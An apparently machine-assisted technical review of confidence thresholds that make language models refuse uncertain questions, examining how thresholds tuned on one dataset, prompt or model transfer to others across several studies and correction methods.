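| 13B | TriviaQA | 52.0% | 25.7% | 64.1% |
| 13B | Natural Questions | 21.9% | 36.5% | 30.4% |
| 13B | PopQA | 23.5% | 47.4% | 37.8% |

The threshold raised accuracy on every dataset. For every 1,000 questions from Natural Questions, the 7B model would give 166 right answers and 834 wrong ones if it never refused. The threshold removed 762 of the wrong answers and 111 of the right ones, leaving 55 right and 72 wrong.

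Whether that is good enough depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains (L = 1), the 7B system scores −17 points per 1,000 questions on Natural Questions, which is far better than the −668 it would get by never refusing but slightly worse than refusing everything. On PopQA it scores +41. The 13B system scores about −249 on Natural Questions and −129 on PopQA, although both systems score more than 200 on TriviaQA.

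The 13B model knew more of the answers on all three datasets, but its users would have seen a larger share of wrong answers. Its threshold was far more lenient, letting through more than half of the questions whose answers the model didn't know on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

A higher S_aware doesn't always mean more accurate answers either. For the 7B model on Natural Questions, Fst-Prob had a higher S_aware than Min-Prob (65.3% vs. 62.4%), but only 33% of the answers shown with Fst-Prob were right, compared with 44% for Min-Prob.

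### How much of the fall comes from harder questions

The 7B model's base accuracy fell from 45.2% on TriviaQA to 16.6% on Natural Questions, and this accounts for about 32 of the 35 points lost in the accuracy of the answers shown. If K_aware and U_aware had stayed at their TriviaQA values of 61.8% and 86.2%, the answers shown would have been 47% accurate, compared with the actual 44%. The order of the calculation makes little difference, because changing K_aware and U_aware first, with base accuracy still at 45.2%, lowers accuracy by less than 3 points.

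The system refused 64.5% of TriviaQA questions and 87% of Natural Questions. It would have refused 78% of Natural Questions if K_aware and U_aware had stayed the same, so changes in those two rates account for about two-fifths of the increase. With K_aware at its TriviaQA value, the system would have answered 103 known questions per 1,000 instead of 55.

On PopQA, the changes in K_aware and U_aware raised the accuracy of the 7B system's answers to 60%, from the 55% expected from the change in base accuracy alone. They also raised the 13B model's accuracy, from an expected 34% to 38%. On Natural Questions, the 13B model's results were close to those expected from the change in base accuracy alone.

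The 7B model's scores on known questions must have been lower on Natural Questions than on TriviaQA, because its K_aware fell from 61.8% to 33.4%. A change in base accuracy can't explain the fall, since K_aware counts only known questions. The fall is also too large to be chance, because the Natural Questions sample had about 332 known questions, which gives a margin of error of about 5 points.

The calibration results in the 2025 version fit this explanation. On TriviaQA, the 7B model's Min-Prob averaged 0.86 for known questions and 0.58 for unknown ones. If those averages had stayed the same on Natural Questions, the overall average there would have been about 0.63. But the average was at most 0.56, because base accuracy was 0.17, the expected calibration error was 0.39, and this error is never smaller than the gap between the average score and base accuracy.

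Longer answers can't be the whole reason, because K_aware with Fst-Prob, which uses only the first token, also fell from 74.6% to 51.5%. Chen and colleagues don't investigate the cause. One possible cause is that search-engine queries allow more than one reasonable answer, so the model divides its probability among them.

Grading errors may also have affected the results. Chen and colleagues graded answers by exact match against reference answers, so a correct answer that the model was confident about could be marked wrong and look like overconfidence on an unknown question. If 20 of the 72 answers marked wrong per 1,000 Natural Questions were correct, accuracy on answered questions would be 59% instead of 44%.

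Two later checks found many such errors. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) graded answers to TriviaQA and Natural Questions by looser string matching, and human checkers found a missed-match rate of 30.1% and a false-match rate of 1.3%. More than half of the missed matches came from incomplete lists of accepted answers. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and judged that exact matching had wrongly rejected 40 of them, 21 from TriviaQA and 19 from Natural Questions. They chose the responses to cover different cases, so these counts do not give an overall error rate. But they suggest that the problem affects both datasets, in which case some of the error cancels out when we compare them.

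### Whether retuning would help

Chen and colleagues conclude that "thresholds derived from a dataset have poor transferability". They base this on a comparison with a model they trained to refuse. They don't report results for a threshold retuned on Natural Questions or PopQA.

The 2025 version provides part of the missing evidence for the 7B model. The AUROC of Min-Prob was 0.83 on TriviaQA, 0.77 on Natural Questions and 0.85 on PopQA, so its ranking was worse on Natural Questions and slightly better on PopQA than on TriviaQA.

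An AUROC also implies a minimum for the best S_aware. The AUROC is the area under a curve that plots K_aware against the share of unknown questions answered, for every threshold. If no threshold has an S_aware above S, the curve can never be more than 2S − 1 above the diagonal, and the area under it is at most

1 − 2(1 − S)².

For an AUROC of 0.77, S must be at least 66%. The transferred threshold reached an S_aware of only 62.4%, so if the AUROC comes from the same test questions, retuning would have raised S_aware by at least about 4 points. This supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion for one score, one model and one dataset. On PopQA, the same formula gives a minimum of 73%, which the transferred threshold exceeded.

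We can estimate the gain from retuning by assuming that the scores of known and unknown questions follow bell curves of equal width. An AUROC of 0.77 then gives a best S_aware of about 70%. By this estimate, the threshold's position caused about two-thirds of the 11.6-point fall from TriviaQA, and the weaker ranking caused the rest. The estimate is rough because many scores cluster near 1, but for TriviaQA it gives 75%, close to the measured 74.0%. For PopQA it gives 77%, so retuning might have gained a few points there too.

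Retuning the threshold for S_aware would not have made the answers more accurate. If K_aware and U_aware were each 70%, the 7B model would answer 37% of Natural Questions instead of 13%, but the share of its answers that were right would fall from 44% to 32%. A developer who cares about accuracy would prefer the transferred threshold, or an even stricter one.

### The model trained to refuse

Chen and colleagues call their training method CoKE, for Confidence-derived Knowledge boundary Expression. It trains the model to refuse in its own words, so nobody has to apply a threshold when the system is in use. The training needs no reference answers:

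1. The model answers the TriviaQA training questions, and the researchers compute Min-Prob for each answer.
2. They treat the 20% of questions with the highest scores as known and the 10% with the lowest as unknown, and leave out the rest. This gives about 23,000 training examples.
3. They put each question in three forms. One asks whether the model knows the answer, one asks the question directly, and one asks whether the model is sure of a given answer.
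4. They train the model to answer the known questions and say "Unknow" to the unknown ones, with matching replies to the other two forms.

If xᵢ is one form of the question and yᵢ the desired reply, the training minimises

−Σᵢ log P(yᵢ|xᵢ) + Σᵢ,ⱼ [P(yᵢ|xᵢ) − P(yⱼ|xⱼ)]²,

where i and j run over the three forms. The first term rewards the desired replies. The second penalises the model for being more certain of its reply in one form than in another. The researchers change only the model's attention layers, because earlier work suggests that factual knowledge is mostly stored elsewhere.

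The table gives the trained models' S_aware and their lead, in percentage points, over each transferred threshold in the 2024 results.

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, CoKE | 75.0% | 70.1% | 77.0% |
| Lead over Min-Prob | 1.0 | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| Lead over Fst-Prob | 2.8 | 4.8 | 3.1 |
| Lead over Prod-Prob | −0.3 | 5.1 | 2.6 |
| 13B, CoKE | 73.3% | 69.2% | 76.4% |
| Lead over Min-Prob | 5.2 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
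| Lead over Fst-Prob | 9.8 | 8.5 | 7.2 |
| Lead over Prod-Prob | 2.6 | 1.2 | 4.3 |

If thresholds transferred worse than CoKE, CoKE's lead over them should be larger on the new datasets than on TriviaQA. It was larger with the 7B model, but with the 13B model it shrank on Natural Questions for all three token scores. The CoKE-trained 13B model lost 4.1 points of S_aware between TriviaQA and Natural Questions, more than any of the three thresholds did.

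Even a growing lead wouldn't prove that the threshold was in the wrong place, because the trained model may have been better at separating known from unknown questions. At the same Min-Prob, it refused unknown questions more often than known ones, so it was using information that the score doesn't contain. CoKE also depends on cut-offs chosen from TriviaQA scores, but it applies them during training instead of afterwards.

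Part of CoKE's lead comes from the way S_aware weighs errors. We can calculate from the 2025 version's breakdown of replies on TriviaQA that the trained 7B model answered 51% of the questions with 71% accuracy. The Min-Prob threshold answered 35% with 79% accuracy. Their S_aware values differ by only one point. But if a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3, the threshold gains about 5 points per 100 questions and the trained model loses 8. On Natural Questions, the trained model correctly answered about 93 of the known questions per 1,000, up from 55, but it also gave at least 132 wrong answers, up from 72.

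The consistency term seems to help S_aware more on new datasets than on TriviaQA. Without it, the 7B model scored 75.6% on TriviaQA, 69.2% on Natural Questions and 74.8% on PopQA. Adding it lowered the score by 0.6 points on TriviaQA but raised it by 0.9 points on Natural Questions and 2.2 points on PopQA. The gain on Natural Questions is small enough to be chance. The term had a much clearer effect on how often the model's replies agreed across different prompts, raising agreement on TriviaQA from 46.3% to 92.1%.

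Chen and colleagues also trained models on labelled answers, replacing the model's wrong answers with "Unknow". These models did better than CoKE on TriviaQA, with an S_aware of 79.4% for the 7B model and 82.0% for the 13B model. On Natural Questions they fell to 66.6% and 69.3%, so training on labels from one dataset also has a transfer problem. The 13B result on Natural Questions is almost the same as CoKE's 69.2%, although Chen and colleagues claim a significant advantage for CoKE on the new datasets.

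### A validation set of 100 questions

Chen and colleagues say in the 2025 version that they chose each threshold using only 100 labelled TriviaQA questions. The Min-Prob and Fst-Prob results are identical in both versions, so the 2024 thresholds for these scores presumably came from the same small sample. With about 50 known and 50 unknown questions, the system's decision on one question changes S_aware by about one point. A few unusual questions could therefore change the threshold substantially.

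This may explain why the 13B thresholds were so lenient. The 2025 version adjusts Prod-Prob for answer length. With this adjustment, the 13B model's K_aware on TriviaQA fell from 90.6% to 65.8% and its U_aware rose from 50.9% to 80.9%, raising S_aware from 70.7% to 73.3%. S_aware fell slightly on the other two datasets, to 67.3% on Natural Questions and 69.6% on PopQA.

With the revised score, transfer looks worse for the 13B model. S_aware now falls by 6.0 points on Natural Questions, compared with 2.7 previously, and by 3.7 on PopQA, where it previously rose by 1.4. The trained model's lead also grows, from zero on TriviaQA to 1.9 points on Natural Questions and 6.8 on PopQA. The losses in the 2024 results may be small partly because the thresholds were already poor on TriviaQA, which left less room for scores to fall on the other datasets. Without AUROC figures for the 13B model, we can't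 separate the effect of the length adjustment from that of the threshold's position.

Moon found that 100 labels were too few for a related task. He used labelled TriviaQA questions to recalibrate the self-grading score of OLMo 3 7B, an open model from 2025, then tested it on an equal mix of TriviaQA and PopQA questions. At a threshold of 0.75, the average payoff per question was −0.042 with 100 labels, +0.023 with 200 and +0.036 with 2,540. Refusing every question would score 0, so using the recalibrated score was worse than refusing everything with 100 labels, but better with 200 or 2,540. The model and test questions were the same each time.

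### Similar tests on newer models

Llama 2 is now several generations old. *Knowledge Boundary Discovery for Large Language Models* also uses K_aware, U_aware and S_aware, but on models from about the same period (ChatGLM2-6B, ChatGLM3-6B and LLaMA 7B-Chat). The closest replications on newer models use a different score and set the threshold from the penalty assigned to errors instead of maximising S_aware.

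Terven and colleagues calibrated Qwen3-14B's self-grading score on TriviaQA, then applied it unchanged to 500 questions from Natural Questions. These are the results with a threshold of 0.65; the counts of right and wrong answers are calculated from the published rates.

| | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 40.2% | 21.2% |
| Accuracy on answered questions | 77.0% | 36.8% |
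| Right answers shown, per 1,000 questions | 310 | 78 |
| Wrong answers shown, per 1,000 questions | 92 | 134 |
| AUROC | 0.779 | 0.648 |

The system answered about half as many questions on Natural Questions as on TriviaQA but gave more wrong answers. Its accuracy on Natural Questions was far below the 65% needed to break even, so it did worse than refusing everything. The 7B Llama model with Min-Prob gave almost the same number of wrong answers per 1,000 questions on both datasets, with 76 on TriviaQA and 72 on Natural Questions.

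A lower base accuracy can't fully explain the newer result, because Qwen's score was also much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on Natural Questions. Terven and colleagues didn't recalibrate the score on that dataset, so we don't know how much of the loss recalibrating with new labels would recover. Some of the extra refusals came from the model itself, which gave no usable candidate answer to 151 of the 500 Natural Questions, compared with 216 of the 2,000 TriviaQA questions.

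Moon's transfers between TriviaQA and PopQA failed in opposite directions at a threshold of 0.75. The results also depended on how strict the threshold was. For OLMo 3 7B, with all 2,540 TriviaQA labels and the mixed test set, the average payoff was +0.112 at a threshold of 0.5 and +0.036 at 0.75, but −0.016 at 0.9, where a wrong answer loses 9 points. On this mixture, the calibration was good enough for the two lower thresholds, but not for an application that penalizes errors very heavily.

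## Other tests of threshold transfer

Four studies from 2026 tested transfer with newer models and other kinds of task, and found some thresholds too strict and others too lenient. Llama-3.1-8B answered only 28.8% of the questions on one benchmark when its threshold came from a harder benchmark, but 69.5% when the threshold came from the same benchmark. Qwen3-4B's error rate rose from 7.3% to 20.3% when the prompt changed but the questions stayed the same. The most favourable results come from long factual answers and from mathematics, although the mathematics experiment mainly tests the score, not the threshold.

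### From MMLU-Pro to ARC-Challenge

Salem and colleagues moved thresholds from MMLU-Pro, a set of academic questions with ten options each, to ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions with four. Their confidence score was the probability of the chosen option, rescaled so that the options' probabilities add up to 1. They again aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among answered questions, with 95% confidence.

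Using its MMLU-Pro threshold, Llama-3.1-8B answered 9.1% of MMLU-Pro questions and 28.8% of questions on ARC, the easier benchmark. The ARC figure is well under half of what the limit allowed there. Salem and colleagues don't report how many of these ARC answers were wrong. The more lenient threshold from ARC had an error rate of 6.7%, so the transferred threshold's rate was probably lower. The drawback of this transfer was therefore unnecessary refusals.

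Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B answered no ARC questions, apparently because they had no working threshold to transfer. Both models got more than 56% of the MMLU-Pro questions wrong, and no threshold met the 10% limit there, so only Llama's results are a test of transfer. A developer would have seen the other two models fail on the validation set, before any change of domain. Salem and colleagues suggest a more complicated explanation, that the scores of these two models differ more between the benchmarks than Llama's do.

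### How many labels from the new domain it takes

Salem and colleagues then gave Llama some labelled ARC questions. In one version they chose the threshold using those labels alone, and in another they pooled those labels with the MMLU-Pro labels. The table shows the share of ARC questions Llama answered.

| ARC labels | ARC labels alone | Pooled with MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 28.8% |
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
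| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

Twenty-five labels are too few to certify any threshold, because a 10% limit requires at least 29 answers without a mistake. With 50 labels, coverage averaged only 27.7%, but any threshold that passes must let through at least 29 of the 50 questions, or 58%. The system must therefore have refused everything in about half of the trials or more. A developer with 50 labels would probably have ended up either close to the best possible coverage or with a system that never answers.

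With 100 or more ARC labels, adding the old MMLU-Pro questions made the results worse. With 500, it cut coverage from 70.4% to 41.7%, presumably because wrong answers on MMLU-Pro counted against thresholds that were safe on ARC.

Salem and colleagues also tried giving more weight to the MMLU-Pro questions whose scores were more typical of ARC. This raised coverage from 28.8% to 37.8% without any ARC labels. They report only coverage for this experiment, so we can't tell whether the error rate stayed within the limit.

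### Natural Questions and TriviaQA

In a second transfer, from Natural Questions to TriviaQA, the system refused every question. Salem and colleagues conclude that question-answering datasets of this kind are "structurally incompatible for threshold transfer". The experiment doesn't support this, because the system also refused every question when its threshold was set using only TriviaQA labels, even with 500 of them. It could not meet a 10% limit on TriviaQA even without transfer.

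Small models may be unable to meet such a strict limit on this dataset, since Qwen2.5-7B answered almost nothing there even under Wang and colleagues' 20% limit. Chen and colleagues transferred thresholds between the same two datasets in the opposite direction. Their thresholds had no error limit to meet, and they still did better than never refusing.

Grading errors could also have contributed. When Salem and colleagues randomly flipped 5% of the ARC labels, Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 84.9% to 56.6%, and with 10% flipped it fell to 8.5%. Such errors make the model look less accurate than it is, so fewer thresholds pass. String matching on TriviaQA can wrongly reject far more than 10% of correct answers, which could by itself make a 10% limit impossible to meet.

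### More hard questions

When Salem and colleagues raised the share of hard questions in ARC-Challenge, they also compared a single threshold with separate thresholds for the three difficulty levels. They set the thresholds using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested them on a mixture that was 50% hard and 17% easy. Each cell gives the error rate among answered questions, averaged across trials, followed by the share of trials in which that rate exceeded 10%.

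| Model | One threshold | A threshold for each level |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 9.9% / 47% | 3.4% / 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.6% / 32% | 3.2% / 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 5.1% / 15% | 4.7% / 11% |

Salem and colleagues call the 47% catastrophic, but Qwen's average error rate was still just within the limit. The single threshold had used up its safety margin without letting through a large number of wrong answers. Some of the excess is also noise in the test. If the true error rate were 9% and the system answered 500 test questions, the measured rate would be above 10% about a fifth of the time.

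Separate thresholds cut the error rate to about a third of the limit for Qwen and Llama, which suggests that the thresholds were stricter than necessary. Salem and colleagues checked this with their full method, which arranges the groups in a tree with the whole dataset at the top. It first tries the threshold of the narrowest group a question belongs to, then those of the wider groups. When the mixture stayed the same, this method reduced Qwen's coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% and Llama's from 69.5% to 47.5%.

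They then set a single threshold that answered as many questions as the full method. On the harder mixture, both approaches answered 35% of the questions for Qwen, and with each, the worst of the three difficulty levels exceeded the limit in 1% of trials. The two were also equal for Llama, and the full method was slightly safer for Gemma. The protection therefore came almost entirely from answering fewer questions. We should expect this when the difficulty levels are ranges of the confidence score, because a question's level then adds no information beyond the score.

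Levels based on another model's scores do add information. With these levels, a single threshold exceeded the limit in 31% to 39% of trials, while separate thresholds exceeded it in 2% to 7%. Salem and colleagues don't compare the two at equal coverage here, so part of the improvement may again come from refusing more questions. A developer would also have to run the second model on every question to know which threshold applies.

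They also tried thresholds by subject on MMLU-Pro. Llama's coverage there fell from 9.1% with one threshold to about 2.7% with the tree of subjects and difficulty levels, and the error rate in the worst group still exceeded the limit by an average of 1.4 percentage points. Llama answered so few questions that this is weak evidence on whether subjects need their own thresholds. None of the four studies takes a threshold from one subject and applies it to another within the same benchmark, for example from law to chemistry, so they don't show how much of a transfer problem comes from subject matter alone.

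### A new prompt for the same questions

Changing the prompt is a cleaner test in one respect, because the questions and reference answers stay the same. Salem and colleagues set thresholds on ARC-Challenge with a standard prompt, then switched to a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning or to one in formal academic language. Each cell gives the share of questions answered and the error rate among them.

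| Model and prompt | Old threshold | Threshold chosen for this prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, standard | 86.9% / 7.3% | same |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning | 67.4% / 20.3% | 36.0% / 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B, formal | 90.0% / 7.8% | 90.0% / 7.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, standard | 72.9% / 7.7% | same |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reasoning | 52.5% / 4.3% | 64.0% / 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, formal | 81.2% / 9.9% | 76.0% / 7.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B, standard | 52.1% / 7.3% | same |
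| Gemma-3-4B, reasoning | 35.4% / 4.8% | 46.0% / 7.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B, formal | 50.4% / 6.2% | 59.9% / 7.3% |

The reasoning prompt made the old threshold too lenient for Qwen and too strict for Llama and Gemma. Someone who had tested only those two would have concluded that switching to reasoning is safe and only reduces coverage somewhat.

Salem and colleagues explain Qwen's result by saying that reasoning spreads its probability over more possibilities, so that even correct answers get lower scores. Lower scores can explain why the system refused more questions, but not why more of its answers were wrong. Per 100 questions, the number of right answers shown fell from about 81 to 54 while wrong ones rose from about 6 to 14, so high scores must have become less reliable. Moving the threshold brought errors back within the limit, but only by cutting coverage to 36%, less than half of Qwen's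 coverage with the standard prompt.

Salem and colleagues also compressed the models by storing their weights at lower precision, which changes the probabilities. When they set a new threshold for each precision, the average error rate stayed within 10%, but Gemma's coverage fell from 29.4% to 5.8% at the lowest precision. They didn't test the old thresholds on the compressed models.

### Nine changes to a system that picks from a list

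In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested refusal thresholds for language models that pick from a fixed list of options, which many companies use for tasks such as sending a customer's message to the right department. For their main experiments, they fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B on four tasks: sorting news stories by topic, judging whether film reviews are positive, answering yes/no questions and answering ARC-Challenge questions.

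They then tested the models in nine new settings:

- Three were new tasks: matching bank customers' messages to one of 77 purposes (Banking77), sorting financial tweets into 20 topics, and answering MMLU questions.
- Two used the news stories again, but with some topics much more common than others.
- One asked the model to match requests to one of 15 purposes or to "none of the above", which was the right choice for half of them (CLINC150).
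- Three changed the list of options for familiar questions by reordering it, rewording it or adding a near-duplicate of one option.

Saeed and colleagues aimed for an error rate of at most 10% among answered questions, certified at 90% confidence with Learn then Test. They compared several scores, the simplest of which was the probability of the top option. A learned score combined this probability with the gap between the top two options, the number of options and a measure of how spread out the probabilities were. An extended score also used the total probability on valid option labels and, for the smaller model, whether reordering the options changed the result.

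The thresholds came from the familiar tasks alone or from those tasks plus two datasets, one of science questions and one of emotions in text. With three training runs per model, there were 27 tests of each rule. The cells give the average coverage, the average error rate and the number of tests in which it exceeded 10%.

| Refusal rule | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability, pooled threshold | 43.4% / 16.0% / 15 | 55.5% / 7.7% / 5 |
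| Learned score, pooled threshold | 37.9% / 6.4% / 5 | 55.8% / 4.8% / 3 |
| Learned score, familiar tasks only | 35.4% / 5.3% / 4 | 61.2% / 6.6% / 6 |
| Extended score, pooled threshold | 39.1% / 7.5% / 8 | 55.9% / 4.7% / 3 |
| Extended score with routing | 33.3% / 5.2% / 4 | 60.1% / 6.2% / 6 |
| Extended score, stricter of two thresholds | 32.8% / 5.8% / 3 | 52.7% / 3.8% / 2 |
| Score that includes distance from familiar data | 27.5% / 5.0% / 4 | 63.5% / 7.7% / 9 |
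| Conformal prediction sets | 53.6% / 24.5% / 14 | 73.8% / 12.1% / 9 |

The last rule builds a set of plausible options and answers only if the set contains exactly one. It limits how often the set omits the right option, not how often the rule answers wrongly, so its poor result here is unsurprising.

The tests reuse the same questions across training runs, so the 15 failures out of 27 are not independent. The gap between the first two rows is still informative because the two scores ranked answers about equally well within each setting. Across the main scores, the AUROC was 0.75 to 0.76 for the smaller model and 0.80 to 0.81 for the larger one. On the smaller model, the top-probability threshold therefore failed three times as often mainly because it was misplaced for some settings, not because its score was worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

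### The number of options

Saeed and colleagues think the top probability transfers badly because the tasks have different numbers of options. With two options, the top probability can't be lower than 0.5, and a value of 0.6 means the model was close to evenly split. With 77 options, 0.6 can mean that one option was far ahead and none of the others got more than 0.05. A single cut-off treats these cases alike, but the learned score can distinguish them because it includes the number of options and the gap between the top two probabilities.

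They offer this as a plausible reason but don't test it separately. A longer list of options also makes the task harder. Qwen3-0.6B chose correctly for 81.2% of the bank messages when it had five options, 62.0% with 20, and 18.6% with all 77. Whatever the threshold, a longer list would change the base accuracy as well as what the score means.

Their results for models without the further training suggest that the number of options isn't the whole explanation. With a pooled threshold on the top probability, neither the original Qwen3-4B nor Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, exceeded the 10% limit in any of the nine settings, although the lists of options were just as varied. On Phi-4-mini, the learned score exceeded the limit in two settings.

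### What the averages hide

A system that refuses everything can't exceed an error limit, which explains several of the apparent successes. For one of the three runs, Saeed and colleagues report results for each setting separately, using the learned score and the pooled threshold. The larger model answered about 93% of the news stories with the new mix of topics, and 6% to 9% of those answers were wrong. It answered no bank messages, financial tweets or CLINC150 requests. On MMLU, the larger model answered 66.5% of the questions with an error rate of 16.0%, and the smaller model answered 18.2% with an error rate of 27.3%.

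With a stricter limit of 5%, the version with routing refused almost every question in the new settings, so its perfect record there is uninformative. It also refused all the familiar questions in five of six runs. Saeed and colleagues had 400 labels for certification, which were too few for such a low limit unless nearly all the answers were right.

Routing was meant to recognise unfamiliar questions by comparing the system's internal representation of each question with those of known data. If a question isn't close enough to any of them, the system uses the stricter of two thresholds, one from the familiar tasks and one from the two extra datasets. This didn't change the number of failures at the 10% limit, because the threshold from the extra datasets was rarely the stricter one. Using the stricter threshold for every question gave the fewest failures in the table, but reduced the larger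 model's coverage from 60.1% to 52.7%. Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after looking at the results and say that it needs confirmation.

They also let the system monitor a stream of questions and switch to the stricter threshold when it raised an alarm. The best detectors detected nearly every complete switch to a new task, typically within about a dozen questions. Even so, many streams that switched to MMLU still had error rates above 10%. Their share fell from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger one.

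Another test removed the correct option from the list, so every answer was wrong. With the learned score and the pooled threshold, the smaller model refused 35.8% of these questions and the larger one only 17.2%. The limit on errors depends on the assumption that one of the options is correct.

### Long factual answers

*When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* applies a threshold to each claim in a long answer instead of to the whole answer. The model splits its answer into short claims and gives a confidence for each. If the confidence is below the threshold, the model writes a series of vaguer versions, such as a year in place of an exact date, and the system keeps the most specific version that passes. If none passes, the system drops the claim.

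To choose the threshold, the researchers find the lowest threshold for each claim in the validation set at which the version shown would be correct. This is zero for a claim that was originally correct. They then use a quantile of these values as the threshold. For a target error rate of 10%, they pick a value high enough for roughly 90% of the claims.

One study tested five models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2, on two benchmarks. LongFact contains detailed questions in 38 subject areas, and FactScore contains requests for biographies. When the threshold was set using 30% of a benchmark's prompts and tested on the same benchmark, the error rate was close to the target. That rate is an average over all five models, so the rates for some models could have been too high and for others too low.

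The transfer from LongFact to FactScore is the clearest favourable result in the four studies because it shows the error rate that a fixed threshold produced on new data. Error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets, even though FactScore seems to be the harder benchmark for most of the models. The average area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better, was 0.39 on FactScore and 0.22 on LongFact.

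Several things made the transfer easier. Both benchmarks ask for facts about particular people or things, and the same automatic fact-checker graded both against Wikipedia. The system could also reduce errors by giving a vaguer answer, such as "born in the 1890s" instead of "born on July 24, 1897". A system that can only answer or refuse doesn't have that option, so a threshold on whole answers might not have transferred as well between the same two benchmarks.

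### School and competition mathematics

The other favourable result comes from *Knowing When to Quit*, where the system can refuse while the model is still working on a problem. A small neural network uses the model's internal state after each token to estimate the probability that the final answer will be right. If the estimate falls below the threshold, the system stops the model and refuses.

The researchers trained this network on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on the much harder OlympiadBench, and vice versa. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which solves 88% of the problems in GSM8K and 43% of those in OlympiadBench, and Phi-3-mini, which solves 87% and 16%. The network trained on GSM8K did almost as well on OlympiadBench as one trained there, and the transfer in the other direction was only slightly worse. In both directions it beat all the other methods, even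 though those had been trained or set up on the test dataset.

With a network trained on OlympiadBench, refusing 90% of the problems raised Phi-3-mini's accuracy on the rest from 16% to 64%, compared with 34% for the best alternative. A network trained on GSM8K came close to the same curve of accuracy against refusal rate, which is good evidence that the score transfers.

These results are weaker evidence about the threshold. The researchers say they kept the threshold from the training dataset, but they report accuracy at each refusal rate, which depends only on the order of the scores. If all the scores were much lower on OlympiadBench, a threshold that refuses 10% of GSM8K problems might refuse nearly all the OlympiadBench ones, and the results would look the same. To judge the threshold, we need to know what share of the new problems it refused.

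Target and actual refusal rates match closely in the same paper, but that result comes from splitting test sets in half, so it doesn't show whether a threshold transfers between school and competition problems. Phi-3-mini's accuracy falls from 87% on the school problems to 16% on OlympiadBench. A network that estimates the probability of success even moderately well should therefore produce much lower values on OlympiadBench, and an unchanged threshold should refuse many more problems.

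### What separates the successes from the failures

A threshold chosen to meet an error limit tends to refuse too many new questions if the validation questions were harder, and to allow too many errors if they were easier. Salem and colleagues tested the extremes by dividing ARC-Challenge into easy and hard questions. No threshold met the 10% error limit on the hard questions, so a system calibrated on them refused all the easy ones too. A threshold set on the easy questions would have let it answer all of them with an error rate of 0.8%. In the opposite test, with the split based on another model's scores, Qwen3-4B had an error rate of 23.3% on the hard questions when its threshold was set on the easy ones.

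A model can refuse every request because its threshold is in the wrong place, as Saeed and colleagues found on CLINC150. After training the models further on labelled examples from the new tasks, they compared the threshold from the familiar tasks with a new one certified on 160 labels from each task. On CLINC150, neither model answered any requests with the old threshold. With the new one, the smaller model answered 44.5% of requests with an error rate of 4.5%, and the larger model answered 67.0% with an error rate of 3.5%.

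With the new threshold, the models also answered none of the bank messages, although their choices were now correct for 56% and 68% of them. The score did not separate a large enough group of reliable answers from the rest, so moving the threshold could not help. Results were even worse on the financial tweets, where the smaller model answered five of 400 and got two wrong, and the larger one answered 22 of 300 and got six wrong. These figures come from a single run, but they show that 160 labels from the right domain don't guarantee a good threshold.

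In most of the transfers that worked, answers with a given score stayed about as reliable as before. The formal prompt hardly changed Qwen's results on ARC-Challenge. In the run Saeed and colleagues give details for, the error rate of the version with routing stayed between 4.4% and 8.8% when the options were reordered or reworded.

It is hard to predict which changes will be this harmless. Qwen's error rate nearly tripled on the same ARC questions when the prompt asked for reasoning. Saeed and colleagues used ARC-Challenge, among other datasets, to set their threshold. MMLU questions have four options, as ARC-Challenge questions do, yet 16% of the larger model's answers to them were wrong.

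## Correcting the threshold or the score for a new domain

A developer with a hundred or more labelled questions from the new domain can often just choose a new threshold, as Salem and colleagues did for ARC-Challenge. A developer with only unlabelled questions from that domain can reweight the old validation set, estimate the model's accuracy or predict a new threshold, but each method assumes something about how the domains differ. If the developer has no questions from the new domain, training a confidence score on a third dataset can still help. The measured gains are moderate, and most of them come from models that are now old.

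### Reweighting the validation questions

Suppose 80% of the validation questions are about general knowledge and 20% are about medicine, while in the new domain it is the other way round. If the model is as accurate on each kind of question as before, the developer already has the right labels, but in the wrong proportions. Importance weighting corrects the proportions by counting each validation question x as w(x) questions, where

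w(x) = (share of new questions that are like x) / (share of validation questions that are like x).

Statisticians call w(x) the density ratio. Here it is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 for a general question and 0.8/0.2 = 4 for a medical one. To estimate the error rate among answered questions in the new domain, we add up the weights of the wrong answers shown and divide by the weights of all the answers shown. These are invented results for 1,000 validation questions:

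| Threshold | General: shown / wrong | Medical: shown / wrong | Error rate without weights | Error rate with weights | Coverage with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 600 / 30 | 100 / 30 | 8.6% | 23.2% | 55% |
| 0.9 | 400 / 8 | 50 / 4 | 2.7% | 6.0% | 30% |

At a threshold of 0.9, for example, the weighted error rate is (8 × 0.25 + 4 × 4)/(400 × 0.25 + 50 × 4) = 18/300, or 6%. A developer who wants at most 10% errors would choose 0.7 without weights, and 23% of the answers shown in the new domain would be wrong. With weights, the developer would choose 0.9.

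Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, brought these weights into conformal prediction. If we apply their method to the conformal abstention rule of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues, the condition for a new question x becomes

(W + w(x))/(T + w(x)) ≤ α,

where W is the total weight of the wrong answers shown and T is the total weight of all validation questions. When every weight is 1, this is the original rule. It still limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, not of the answers shown.

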